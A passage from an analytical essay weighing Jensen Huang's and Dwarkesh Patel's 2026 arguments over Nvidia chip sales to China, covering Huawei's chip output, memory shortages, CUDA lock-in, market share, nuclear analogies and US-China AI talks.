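Huang also predicted that China would not stay at 7 nanometres. Epoch AI expects some progress, but it doubts that SMIC will get beyond the equivalent of 5 nanometres this decade without extreme ultraviolet machines. Huawei plans to make up for this by stacking layers of logic, and the first Ascend chip made that way is due in 2030.

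If a 910C does a third to a half of the work of an H200, as Patel's ratio implies, a sale of 100,000 H200s would replace 200,000 to 300,000 Huawei chips, or between a quarter and three eighths of Huawei's entire output for 2025. Huang's reply that Chinese buyers "use twice as many" corresponds to 200,000. Each 910C holds 128 gigabytes of memory, or eight of the 16-gigabyte stacks in the stockpile, so 200,000 to 300,000 of them would use up 1.6 to 2.4 million stacks.

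Replacing the H200s with Chinese parts would be even harder. Two of the new 950DTs roughly match one H200 at 8 bits, so replacing 100,000 H200s would take 200,000 950DTs, more than four fifths of the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026. As Huang said, a lab can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, but only if it can get enough.

### Joining weaker chips together

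Huawei sells a system built for the approach Huang described. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 of the 910C chips through optical cables, while Nvidia's rack for the same purpose holds 72 chips. SemiAnalysis judged that having five times as many chips more than makes up for each chip having only a third of the performance of a Blackwell. In *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment*, Liao defends Huang on this point, arguing that people should judge Huawei by whole systems, including their networks, memory and software, because China may never need a chip that equals Nvidia's.

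ChinaTalk disagrees, arguing that a network can never deliver data to a chip as fast as the chip's own memory can. In a group of eight Blackwell chips, for example, the memory delivers 64 terabytes a second in total and the network only 14.4. Using weaker chips means splitting a model into more pieces, so the chips spend more time exchanging results and waiting for one another. ChinaTalk warns that in a very large training run, the delays could even stop the model from learning properly.

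Joining chips together can still work despite this drawback. When a lab divides a model among many chips, each chip reads its piece from its own memory, so the memory speeds add up. The 384 chips in Huawei's system can together read about 1,230 terabytes a second, more than twice as much as 72 Blackwell chips. The network carries only the data the chips exchange, and how long that takes depends on the model and how well engineers have divided it.

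Communication between chips probably slows a system more as it gets larger. Huawei planned to ship one with 8,192 chips in late 2026, in which messages between distant chips must pass through shared links that may be congested. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well this works.

Huawei's software has caused more trouble so far than its networks. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese lab DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek has since made more use of Huawei's chips. It released a preview of its V4 model on 24 April 2026, nine days after Patel published the interview, and said that it had optimised the model for Ascend. Reuters later reported that some Ascend chips were used in the training, according to Cunningham's *The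 DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, but Huawei did not specify the stage of training. The first stage, in which a model learns from trillions of fragments of text, takes far more computing power than the later ones, so a lab could do the later stages on Huawei chips and still depend on Nvidia for most of the computing.

Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for some years. It also predicts that they can train on Chinese chips, at a higher cost, when they have no alternative.

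### Cheap electricity and better algorithms

Huawei's Horinger site has 170 megawatts of power for its computers, or about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.1 kilowatts each. Horinger therefore uses about twice as much electricity as OpenAI for the same nominal computing power. As Huang said, a country with power to spare can tolerate this.

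The cost of the rest of the data centre matters more. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger cost $6.4 billion. Huawei would need about six such sites to match Project Rainier, and together they would cost almost $40 billion and need about a gigawatt of power. A government could pay for that, but China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Half a million H100-equivalents would also take up more than half of Huawei's estimated output for 2026.

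A country with plenty of electricity can make do with less efficient chips, but it still needs chips. Huang told Patel that China had data centres "sitting completely empty, fully powered", as evidence that it could easily expand. But Patel's argument also started from spare power, since a country with electricity and buildings waiting lacks only the chips. A country short of electricity would gain less from each imported chip, because it might have to switch off an old one to run it. Several commentators whom Mowshowitz quotes made the same point, and Huang did not answer it.

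Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. This supports Huang's claim that China can build a Mythos-class model with the chips it has, since a later developer will need less computing power than Anthropic did in early 2026. But it gives little support to his claim that chips don't matter in the competition between the two countries, because an American lab that learns of a better method can use it too, on many more chips. Researchers also need computing power to find such methods, as ChinaTalk observed.

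While making this argument, Huang also said that Chinese researchers come up with very smart algorithms "because they're limited in compute". The economics writer Noah Smith, in *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate* (2026), saw this as an admission that undid Huang's earlier claim that China has abundant compute. The two statements are compatible if Huang meant that China has enough for one model like Mythos but too little for everything else its labs want to do. But in that case more chips would help the labs, which was Patel's point.

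Smith also asked why companies pay so much for Nvidia's chips if cheap older ones do just as well. This objection is weaker than it looks, because American companies are short of electricity and will pay a great deal for efficient chips, while Chinese companies might manage with worse ones. Chinese labs have spare power but still choose Nvidia when they can, which is stronger evidence against Huang's claim.

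### One training run and many copies

A country with much less computing power can still match a single project of its rival, but it can't match everything the rival does. Suppose one country has ten million AI chips and another has one million of the same kind. If the first uses 3% of its chips for a training run, the second can match that run with 30% of its own. If the first uses more than a tenth of its chips, the second doesn't have enough to keep up and would need longer to do the same run.

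No American lab seems to have come near that limit. Project Rainier held about 3.5% of the American total at the end of 2025. At Epoch AI's ratio of seven to one, China could have matched Rainier with about a quarter of its own computing power. So Huang's argument about training is sound in principle, but in practice China would have to gather the chips, connect them and make the software work.

Running the finished model is different, because the smaller country can't make up for having fewer chips by concentrating them. If each copy occupies ten chips, the larger country can run a million copies, while the smaller one can run 100,000 using every chip it has. If the smaller country keeps back 30% of its chips to train its next model, it can run only 70,000 copies.

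This supports Patel's view that computing power matters after training, but the gap is much smaller than the one he described. A tenfold shortage of chips would reduce his million AI hackers to 100,000, rather than to a thousand. If each copy attacked a different, equally weak network and succeeded as often as Mythos Preview did in AISI's first test, they would take over about 30,000 networks instead of 300,000, which would still worry American companies.

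The count of H100-equivalents may understate China's disadvantage in running models. A model generates its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each token, so slow memory slows generation. Half of the chips Huawei is making in 2026 have no high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei designed them mainly for the earlier step, in which the model processes its instructions and any accompanying material. They would suit an AI hacker when it has to process a large amount of code, but not during the long reasoning and writing that follow.

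### What Chinese models have achieved

By December 2026, GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese lab Zhipu, had nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits. On that evidence, Huang was largely right that China could reach the threshold.

However, the exploit test does not measure whether a model can carry out a long attack on a network by itself, as Mythos Preview did in AISI's simulations. GLM-5.3's success also does not prove that Chinese chips were enough, because Chinese labs can use Nvidia chips that they bought legally or that were smuggled in. They can also rent computing power abroad, which American rules generally allow. Epoch AI left this rented power out of its estimate of smuggling, and the Chinese totals above do not include it either. A model trained on rented power would show that China can get enough computing power, but it would be little evidence that China could do without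 American technology.

There is also no way to know how much sooner Zhipu would have finished with more chips. The success of GLM-5.3 is evidence against the view that export controls would prevent such a model, but it does not show whether they delayed it.

### The case against Huang and the case for him

Mowshowitz, who disclosed that he owns Nvidia shares, accused Huang of contradicting himself. By his account, Huang claimed that Nvidia's chips are far better than Huawei's, but also that China needs nothing better than Huawei's. Huang also claimed that America is so far ahead that a few sales do no harm, but that it will lose the world's second-largest market without them. Mowshowitz called the claim that China has all the chips it needs "Obvious Nonsense". Patel raised a similar objection with Huang, asking how Nvidia could be certain to beat Huawei on quality if China would do the same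 things without Nvidia.

Huang replied that a buyer without a better choice takes the only one available. This is reasonable, and his two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because a chip can be better than its rival and still be replaceable by it. But to replace Nvidia's chips fully, Huawei would have to make enough extra chips to cover the difference in quality, and the memory shortage prevents that for now. Mowshowitz's conclusion that sales would add to China's computing power is therefore well founded.

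He also made an argument that Patel had left out. Nvidia can't make enough chips for all its customers, as Huang agreed earlier in the interview, so each chip sold to China is one that another customer doesn't get. A sale would therefore increase China's computing power and reduce America's. The effect may be smaller for older products such as the H200 than for the newest ones, if Nvidia can make the older ones on production lines it no longer needs for anything else. Huang also expected any supply chain shortage to last no more than two or three years, but Patel called those same years critical.

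Mowshowitz overstates his case in places. He wrote, without giving a source, that China had about as much computing power as the United States before the export controls. He also attributed Huang's position solely to concern for Nvidia's sales. Huang has an obvious interest in those sales, but that isn't evidence about whether China has enough chips.

The best defence of Huang rests on a narrower claim than the one he made: export controls could not, in 2026, have removed the risk of China building one model as capable as Mythos Preview. One training run uses a small part of a large country's computing power. China has logic factories, electricity and skilled researchers, and its engineers have found ways to make weaker chips work together. Better algorithms also keep lowering the computing power a given ability requires. GLM-5.3 is evidence for this narrower claim.

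That defence is weaker for large sales than for small ones. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would supply more AI computing power than Chinese factories could turn out in a year before 2028 or 2029. Such a sale would more than double China's total AI computing power, based on ChinaTalk's estimate of what it had in April. A lab that received a proportionate share of the new chips could finish the same training run in less than half the time, or run more than twice as many copies of the model afterwards.

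## Huang's claim that selling chips keeps developers on American technology

Huang's main argument to Patel for selling chips to China was that half of the world's AI developers are there, and the United States should want all of them to build on the American tech stack. Their open-weight models would then run best on Nvidia chips, he said, and as the models spread to India, Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, buyers there would choose American hardware to run them. If Chinese developers could not get Nvidia chips, they would write for Huawei's, and buyers elsewhere would choose Huawei's too.

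Huang said Chinese labs contribute more open models than anyone else. He feared that these models would run only on foreign chips, leaving American chips with only the closed ones.

### How a model comes to favour one chip

In principle, any AI chip with enough memory can work with the parameters of an open-weight model, which are just numbers. The software that does the calculating ties the model to a particular kind of chip. Programmers write small programs called kernels, each of which tells the chip how to carry out one operation, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. A fast kernel takes account of how the chip stores and moves data, which differs from one maker to another. If a lab writes its kernels in CUDA, its model runs well on Nvidia chips, but someone has to redo much of that work before the model runs as well on Huawei's.

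Huang said that several hundred million Nvidia processors are in use and that every cloud company offers them, so developers who write in CUDA can run their programs almost anywhere. CUDA is also well tested, so programmers whose code fails can usually assume the mistake is their own. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), he explained that Nvidia had needed a community of developers from early on because algorithms written for ordinary processors worked poorly on its chips and had to be rewritten.

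Huang describes the AI industry as a "five-layer cake" of energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. He told Patel that America has to win every layer, and that applications matter most. He asked why Patel wanted the chip layer to lose a whole market to benefit another layer, and complained that Patel was fixated on "that one company", evidently Anthropic. On Huang's view, a lost chip sale is a loss for the country as well as for Nvidia, which helps his case. But his argument is about winning markets, and Patel was asking about harm that a model could do to people outside the industry.

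Huang also cited a precedent, saying that policies like those Patel was defending had driven the American telecommunications industry out of most of the world, until the country no longer controlled its own networks. He named no company or law. A joint investigation by the chairmen of two House committees, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), gives a different account. The House intelligence committee warned in 2012 that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE endangered American networks, but small and mostly rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. This account supports Huang's fear that a good-enough Chinese product can take hold abroad, but not his explanation, because the chairmen blame low prices and a slow response and mention no restriction on American exports.

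### Patel's doubts about lock-in

Patel did not believe that developers were so closely tied to Nvidia. American labs already run their models on several makers' chips. Earlier in the interview, he had pointed out that five large cloud companies provide 60% of Nvidia's revenue and have the resources to write their own kernels. Huang answered that switching takes a lot of work and that models tuned for Nvidia don't run better elsewhere. He then brought up customers in the global south and the Middle East, who would use a model "out of the box".

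Huang and Patel could both be right, because they were talking about different customers. A small company will probably choose a chip that runs its model well without extra work, while a leading lab can pay engineers to adapt its software to a different chip. Only a lab with many skilled engineers could build a Mythos-class model, so lock-in is weakest for the customers who worried Patel.

Patel also asked how selling chips now would help America win in the long term. He said Tesla had sold excellent electric cars in China and Apple excellent phones, but neither had locked buyers in, and Chinese makers of both products were now dominating. Huang replied that "we are not a car". He said drivers can easily change brands, but computing platforms such as x86 and ARM, the two main designs for ordinary processors, are hard to replace.

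This answers the Tesla example better than the Apple one. The iPhone has its own operating system and developers, much as Nvidia does, yet by Patel's account Apple did not keep the Chinese market. Huang's own examples also show that an established platform can lose ground. He told Stratechery that some customers still need x86 because they don't want to move their software, while others are happy with ARM.

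Huang's remark about a "loser premise" followed Patel's point that Chinese labs could buy Nvidia chips and still use other chips later, as American labs do. Huang took this to mean that Nvidia would lose the Chinese market even if it competed there. He told Patel that he was "not talking to somebody who woke up a loser", and that the premise made no sense to him. He was rejecting a commercial forecast, not dismissing the danger of cyber attacks or a question about Nvidia's responsibility. The distinction matters because Barry quotes the phrase in his essay. Huang later accepted that Nvidia might fail in China: "If we lose it, we lose it. But why do we concede it?"

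Patel's last objection was about exports. He argued that if Nvidia moves to 1.6 nanometres while Chinese manufacturers stay at 7, a Chinese model would have to be tuned so closely to Chinese chips that it ran better on them than on far more advanced American ones. Huang repeated that the process node matters less than design and software.

Neither Patel nor Huang mentioned price. Suppose that an Nvidia chip does four times as much work as a Huawei chip and costs three times as much. Nvidia then gives the buyer a third more work per dollar. Tuning would have to speed up a model on Huawei's chip by more than a third, with no matching gain on Nvidia's, before Huawei became the better purchase. If Huawei halved its price, it would be the better purchase without any tuning. These invented figures leave out electricity, which would favour Nvidia, but they show that Huawei could win customers abroad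 without matching Nvidia's chips, as it did with telecommunications equipment.

Huawei would also need spare chips to export, and the memory shortage leaves it with few. Nvidia's sales in China could even work against Huang's aim, because Huawei might have more chips left to sell abroad if Chinese companies bought more from Nvidia.

### Whether Nvidia can be both better and unnecessary

Patel objected that Nvidia's chips could not be both far better than Huawei's and unnecessary to China. That objection holds only if Chinese labs would work just as quickly and cheaply without Nvidia. If they would carry on more slowly or at greater expense, both claims can be true, which fits Huang's reply about buyers who take the only chip available. But Patel's point about marginal compute then stands, because a sale would let a Chinese lab do the same work sooner.

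Huang tried to avoid this conclusion. When Patel said that better chips meant more computing power, Huang replied that Nvidia's chips were better because they were easier to program. But easier programming has much the same effect. If good software lets a lab use 40% of its chips' theoretical speed instead of 20%, the lab can do twice as much training, just as if it had bought twice as many chips.

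Huang then conceded the point. "And of course we're going to send them compute," he said. "So what?" He said America would benefit from having developers on its tech stack and from the spread of models that run best on it. After that, he and Patel disagreed only about whether the benefit outweighed the downside, and Huang never said how large he thought the downside was.

Huang could have made a narrower, less dangerous proposal to sell China weaker chips. Lock-in depends on how many developers write in CUDA, which runs on old Nvidia chips as well as new ones. Nvidia could therefore keep many of those developers while adding less of the computing power that creates the danger. Huang came close to proposing this when he said that nobody was advocating "all or nothing" and that America should always have the best technology first. But weaker chips also give a lab less reason to stay with Nvidia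 once Huawei sells something comparable.

### Which chips Chinese labs have used

Huang told Patel that it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek came out on Huawei first. DeepSeek soon announced that it had optimised V4 for Huawei's chips, but later evidence suggests that it had started the model on Nvidia's.

The evidence comes from Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, an analysis Will DePue published in November 2026. Before training starts, a chip fills the model with random numbers in a pattern that depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. DePue looked for traces of this pattern in labs' published parameters. His method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

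Both versions of DeepSeek V4 matched Blackwell chips, as did recent models from three other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu and Tencent matched the older Hopper generation. But DePue found no trace of Nvidia in the parameters of LongCat-2.0, which the food delivery company Meituan had announced it trained entirely on another kind of specialised AI chip.

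The method identifies the chip on which a lab started a model. The lab probably also trained the model on that chip, but the method doesn't prove this, and it doesn't show where the chips were or how the lab got access to them. Exporting Blackwell chips to China requires an American licence, and DePue knew of no reports that the government had granted one.

Huang was right in April that leading Chinese models were built on American technology. But the labs had stayed with Nvidia even when they could not legally import its best chips. This supports his view that developers find CUDA hard to leave, but weakens his view that America must approve more sales to keep them. DeepSeek V4 also undermines his argument by showing that a lab can train a model on Nvidia chips and then tune it for Huawei's.

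DeepSeek has since moved closer to Huawei. In June, the Shenzhen government announced that a Huawei-led team had used 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to refine DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model after its main training run, a stage called post-training (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, observed that Chinese chips had succeeded at running models but still struggled to train them.

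On 30 September, DeepSeek published versions of its core software for Huawei's Ascend chips. By December it had also published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on them, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). These releases make it easier for others to leave Nvidia, as Huang had feared, because a company that wants to run DeepSeek's models on Huawei chips no longer has to write all the kernels itself.

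The next step would be to train a whole model on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek reportedly plans to do this with V5 in 2027, using the Ascend 950 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). Bryan Shan and Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028 or even 2027. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026), they explain that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs" and that Huawei has no leading lab of its own to prove its chips. They also mention pressure from inside and outside the company to build a fully Chinese system.

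According to their explanation, a shortage of Nvidia chips helped push DeepSeek towards Huawei, as Huang had warned. But the shortage also means that export controls were limiting what DeepSeek could do, as intended.

### Nvidia's shrinking share of the Chinese market

Huang has said that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before export controls, according to AP's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). Nvidia's share was 55% in 2025, according to a Chinese-language column, 快科技's *出口管制埋下伏笔！黄仁勋离职前英伟达已遭遇国产芯片冲击* (2026). It fell to 34% in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's reached 28%, according to figures from market research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

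Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips to China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, which implies a drop of about 530,000 from about 1.2 million. Huawei's shipments rose by at most 270,000, to 572,000. Smaller Chinese suppliers made up some of the difference, as nine of the eleven Chinese companies that IDC tracks shipped more. Huawei alone did not replace Nvidia chip for chip, although Huang's talk of easy substitution would suggest that it did.

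These counts don't measure computing power, because the chips vary so much. IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it counted, or whether they included the most advanced Blackwell chips, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Huang has put Nvidia's share in China at zero. Duprey (2026), in *Jensen Huang Said Its China AI Business Was Dead*, contrasts this with $3.2 billion in Chinese procurement records that Reuters found.

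Market share is also a poor guide to which chips train the best models. DePue estimates that the main training runs for the recent Chinese models each used roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months, far fewer than the 678,000 chips Nvidia shipped. Huawei could therefore win most of the Chinese market while the leading labs kept training on Nvidia chips. The headline of Li (2026), *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, described the situation in July this way.

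American controls explain only part of Nvidia's decline. Chinese companies need their own government's approval to import Nvidia chips, even those that American rules allow, and Beijing promotes local alternatives, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026). AP reports that Beijing was already encouraging domestic chips when President Trump agreed to sales of the H200. In November, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping the H200 to China, according to the China Money Network column.

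Nvidia needs permission from both Washington and Beijing to compete in China, but Huang spoke to Patel as though Washington alone decided. If Washington allows more sales but Beijing wants Chinese companies to use Chinese chips, Nvidia may get a few orders without keeping Chinese developers on CUDA.

### Chinese models in American companies

Huang's claim also depends on Chinese models spreading abroad, and they have. The House chairmen found that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were inexpensive, easy to customise and nearly as capable as the best American ones. They studied Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists customer assistance, coding and taking inventory among the uses.

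Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. It estimated that replacing one of them, built into a larger system, could take six months. Neither company had paid the Chinese developers anything.

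The six-month estimate shows that lock-in can be real, but here the customer depends on a model, not a chip. Airbnb runs Qwen on servers in the United States, which probably use American chips. If so, a Chinese model is bringing business to the American tech stack, as Huang hoped. The chairmen see this as a threat. They want American companies to offer competitive open-weight models, while Huang told Patel that America should not "suffocate" open-source work from China.

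Some Chinese strategists reason much as Huang does. The chairmen quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who recommend combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding" to make other countries depend on China. In a headline in its *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the House Select Committee on China accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to Chinese models.

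There is less evidence for the last step, in which foreign buyers choose chips to suit Chinese models. The reasons the chairmen give for the models' popularity include price and performance, but not the hardware the models run on. American companies are a weak test because they can easily rent Nvidia chips. Customers in countries where Huawei sells data centres would be a better test.

### Mueller's case against the controls

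Milton Mueller, director of the Internet Governance Project, makes a broader argument than Huang's in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*. He says export controls rest on three false premises: that AI is a weapon in an arms race, that America can hold back China's whole digital sector by controlling chips, and that it can keep its lead by walling off its best products. He thinks America became the leader in digital technology through open markets. He also accuses large American companies of lobbying for controls to protect themselves from foreign competition.

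Mueller's argument about China is close to Huang's. He writes that Chinese companies were willing customers of American suppliers, and that cutting them off from the best chips only helps Beijing achieve the self-sufficiency it wants. This is plausible, because a Chinese company with free access to Nvidia's chips would have a commercial reason to resist pressure to buy Huawei's, and the controls weaken that reason.

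But some of his evidence supports the other side. He points out that Beijing discourages purchases from Nvidia and that in May 2024 it launched Big Fund III, a $47 billion investment in its chip industry. Beijing set up the first Big Fund in 2014, eight years before Washington imposed its first broad controls on AI chips. China was therefore trying to replace foreign chips long before the controls, and would probably have continued without them. Selling more chips might slow that effort but would be unlikely to end it.

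Mueller cites American policy on cryptography as a precedent. In the 1990s, the government treated encryption software as a weapon and tried to restrict its export, but backed down after businesses and civil society protested. Mueller credits the reversal with a more secure internet and American leadership in the market for digital certificates. The comparison fits open-weight models better than chips. Anyone can copy a program or a set of parameters, but only a few factories can make advanced chips, and they depend on machines and memory that are also hard to get.

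Supporters of export controls can accept that Huawei will gain customers, and even that the controls will speed this up, if Chinese labs have less computing power during the few years that Patel called critical. Huang and Mueller put more weight on what happens afterwards, when China may have a complete chip industry and fewer reasons to buy from America. Events in 2026 partly support both views, since DeepSeek was short of computing power but was also building the software that would let it do without Nvidia.

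### A cyber attack from the American tech stack

Even if Huang's strategy fully succeeded, it would not resolve Patel's original worry. If every Chinese developer wrote in CUDA and every Chinese model ran best on Nvidia chips, a model capable of exploiting zero-days could still do so. Huang admitted that building on the American tech stack did not guarantee protection against such attacks.

A model built on American technology may already have been used in an attack. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House chairmen cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for testing computer defences, powered by a DeepSeek model. According to DePue, DeepSeek started both V3 and V4 on Nvidia chips, so the model was probably a product of the American tech stack. Zhipu's newest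 readable models also started on Nvidia hardware, and Fasano and colleagues found that its GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits by itself.

China's dependence on Nvidia could give Washington some influence, because Washington could threaten to cut off the supply after an attack. Huang didn't make this argument to Patel, and it would fit awkwardly with the rest of his case, since carrying out the threat would mean imposing the kind of controls he opposes. A cutoff also wouldn't affect chips already in Chinese data centres or open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

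## What Huang said about the danger itself: weapon comparisons, talks with China and defensive AI

Huang argued mostly about China's capacity and America's market share, but he addressed the danger directly in several passages, usually in response to Patel comparing chips to weapons.

### Boeing, uranium and electricity

Patel took his first comparison from Dario Amodei. As Patel retold it, praising chip sales for spreading the American tech stack is like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and bragging that Boeing made the missile casings. Huang replied that comparing AI to any of that was "lunacy".

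Amodei's remark is about the tech stack. If a sale is dangerous enough, an American company's share in the product doesn't make it a good sale. That is true, and Huang never answered it. But the remark also assumes that selling chips is about as dangerous as selling nuclear weapons, which Huang rejected.

Patel then compared AI to enriched uranium. He said that both have good and bad uses, and that America still doesn't want to send enriched uranium to other countries. Huang called this "a lousy analogy" and later said that Nvidia's product is "a chip that they can make themselves".

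Patel was wrong on the facts, because countries routinely sell one another enriched uranium as reactor fuel. They can do this fairly safely because reactors and bombs use different grades of uranium. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3% to 5%, and bombs usually about 90%, so a government can sell reactor fuel and refuse to sell bomb material. AI chips are harder to separate by use, because the same H200 can run a model that answers customers' questions or one that looks for zero-days. The closest equivalent to a grade is a chip's speed, but a lab with enough slower chips can still do much of the same work.

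Huang's point that China can make the chips itself is weaker than it sounds. China also enriches its own uranium and has had nuclear weapons since 1964, but nobody concludes that America should sell it weapons-grade material. Whether to sell depends on how much the buyer can make itself, and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits how many AI chips China can produce.

China's nuclear arsenal does show a different problem with the analogy. Governments control uranium mainly to stop countries without a bomb from building one, whereas Patel was arguing only for a delay and fewer copies of the model afterwards.

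A bomb also requires a minimum amount of material. The International Atomic Energy Agency puts it at roughly 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. A country with a tenth of that has no weapon. The analogy therefore fits Huang's reasoning, which assumed a threshold, better than Patel's view that every extra chip helped.

In practice, the most important difference between uranium and chips is how much an outsider can see. Inspectors can weigh uranium, measure its enrichment, seal the containers and leave cameras running. A visitor looking at racks in a data centre can't tell whether the chips are being used to write advertisements or exploits. The seller has to trust the buyer, who may rent the chips to somebody else. So although a chip is far less dangerous than a bomb, its seller finds it harder to ensure peaceful use than a seller of reactor fuel does.

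Patel later dropped most of the comparison, saying that AI is not a nuclear weapon but "enables a weapon of a kind". Huang replied that the same logic would justify restricting microprocessors, electricity and DRAM, computers' main memory.

This is a good reply to anyone who wants to restrict everything an attacker needs, but a poor one to Patel, whose argument depended on chips being scarce. Huang himself said China had power to spare, so more electricity would not let a Chinese lab run more AI hackers, while more chips would.

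Huang's example of DRAM is a closer comparison. Patel pointed out that America already restricts the technology for making the most advanced kinds. Huang replied that American companies sell a lot of DRAM and ordinary processors to China, "and I think it's right." Both were correct. High-bandwidth memory is a stack of DRAM chips, and the US government restricts its export but allows exports of ordinary memory. The government had therefore already separated dangerous memory from harmless memory, which Huang was suggesting nobody could sensibly do.

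Huang also objected that Americans will hate and fear AI if such comparisons lead them to think of it as a kind of nuclear bomb. He likened this to warnings about automation, which could scare students away from radiology and leave hospitals short of staff. The risk of scaring people is a reason to choose words carefully, but it doesn't affect whether more chips would help an attacker.

### The talks Huang asked for

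Huang's main remedy was to talk to China. He told Patel that turning China into an enemy was probably not the way to a safe world, although he also called it an adversary. He said American and Chinese researchers needed to be in contact and the two sides should try to agree on "what not to use the AI for." He said such talks were "glaringly missing" and blamed America's attitude towards China.

Huang was right that the U.S. and China had no official talks on AI in April. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, the two governments had held one dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

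Scholars and industry experts from the two countries do meet unofficially, in what diplomats call Track II dialogues. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has broadcast a discussion among people with long experience of these dialogues. The dialogues can give governments ideas but cannot commit them to anything.

Trump and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May, but official talks did not resume until September. Early that month, Xiao (2026) noted in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two countries had gone more than two years without such a dialogue. Huang was at the Beijing summit and the next one, in Washington in September, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

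In early September, The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks* carried a Reuters report that the US wanted to cooperate with China on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI. American officials had also suggested that labs in both countries "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. Reuters' source said the US was worried about a future Chinese model at the level of Mythos.

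Officials discussed AI later that month during broader trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).

At the Washington summit a few days later, the governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the next round of the dialogue would be in November. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. In mid-November the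 governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. After the meeting, he announced an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He mentioned no agreement on cyber attacks, and it is unclear whether the planned November round of the dialogue took place.

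The Shenzhen agreement would do little about the attack Patel described. In his scenario, a person or a government directs the AI hackers, so an official who personally ordered a million of them into American networks would not violate the agreement.

In the same interview Bessent said that "dangerous" Chinese models were already being used in cyber attacks, and that the best defence was for American labs to stay ahead. His answer to the danger was closer to Patel's than to Huang's. The Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before Trump and Xi met in 2026, which also counts against Huang's suggestion that treating China as an adversary hinders dialogue.

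Timing was a bigger problem for Huang's remedy. The governments agreed on an incident channel more than five months after the interview, and by then Zhipu had released GLM-5.3.

Some critics thought talking was pointless. In *Jensen vs. Dwarkesh on China Chips* (2026), the technology writer Daniel Miessler accepted Huang's wish to keep China reliant on American technology but called Huang's answer about researchers the worst moment of the interview. He wrote that there would be no "sorting it out" because China steals whatever it can and lies about it.

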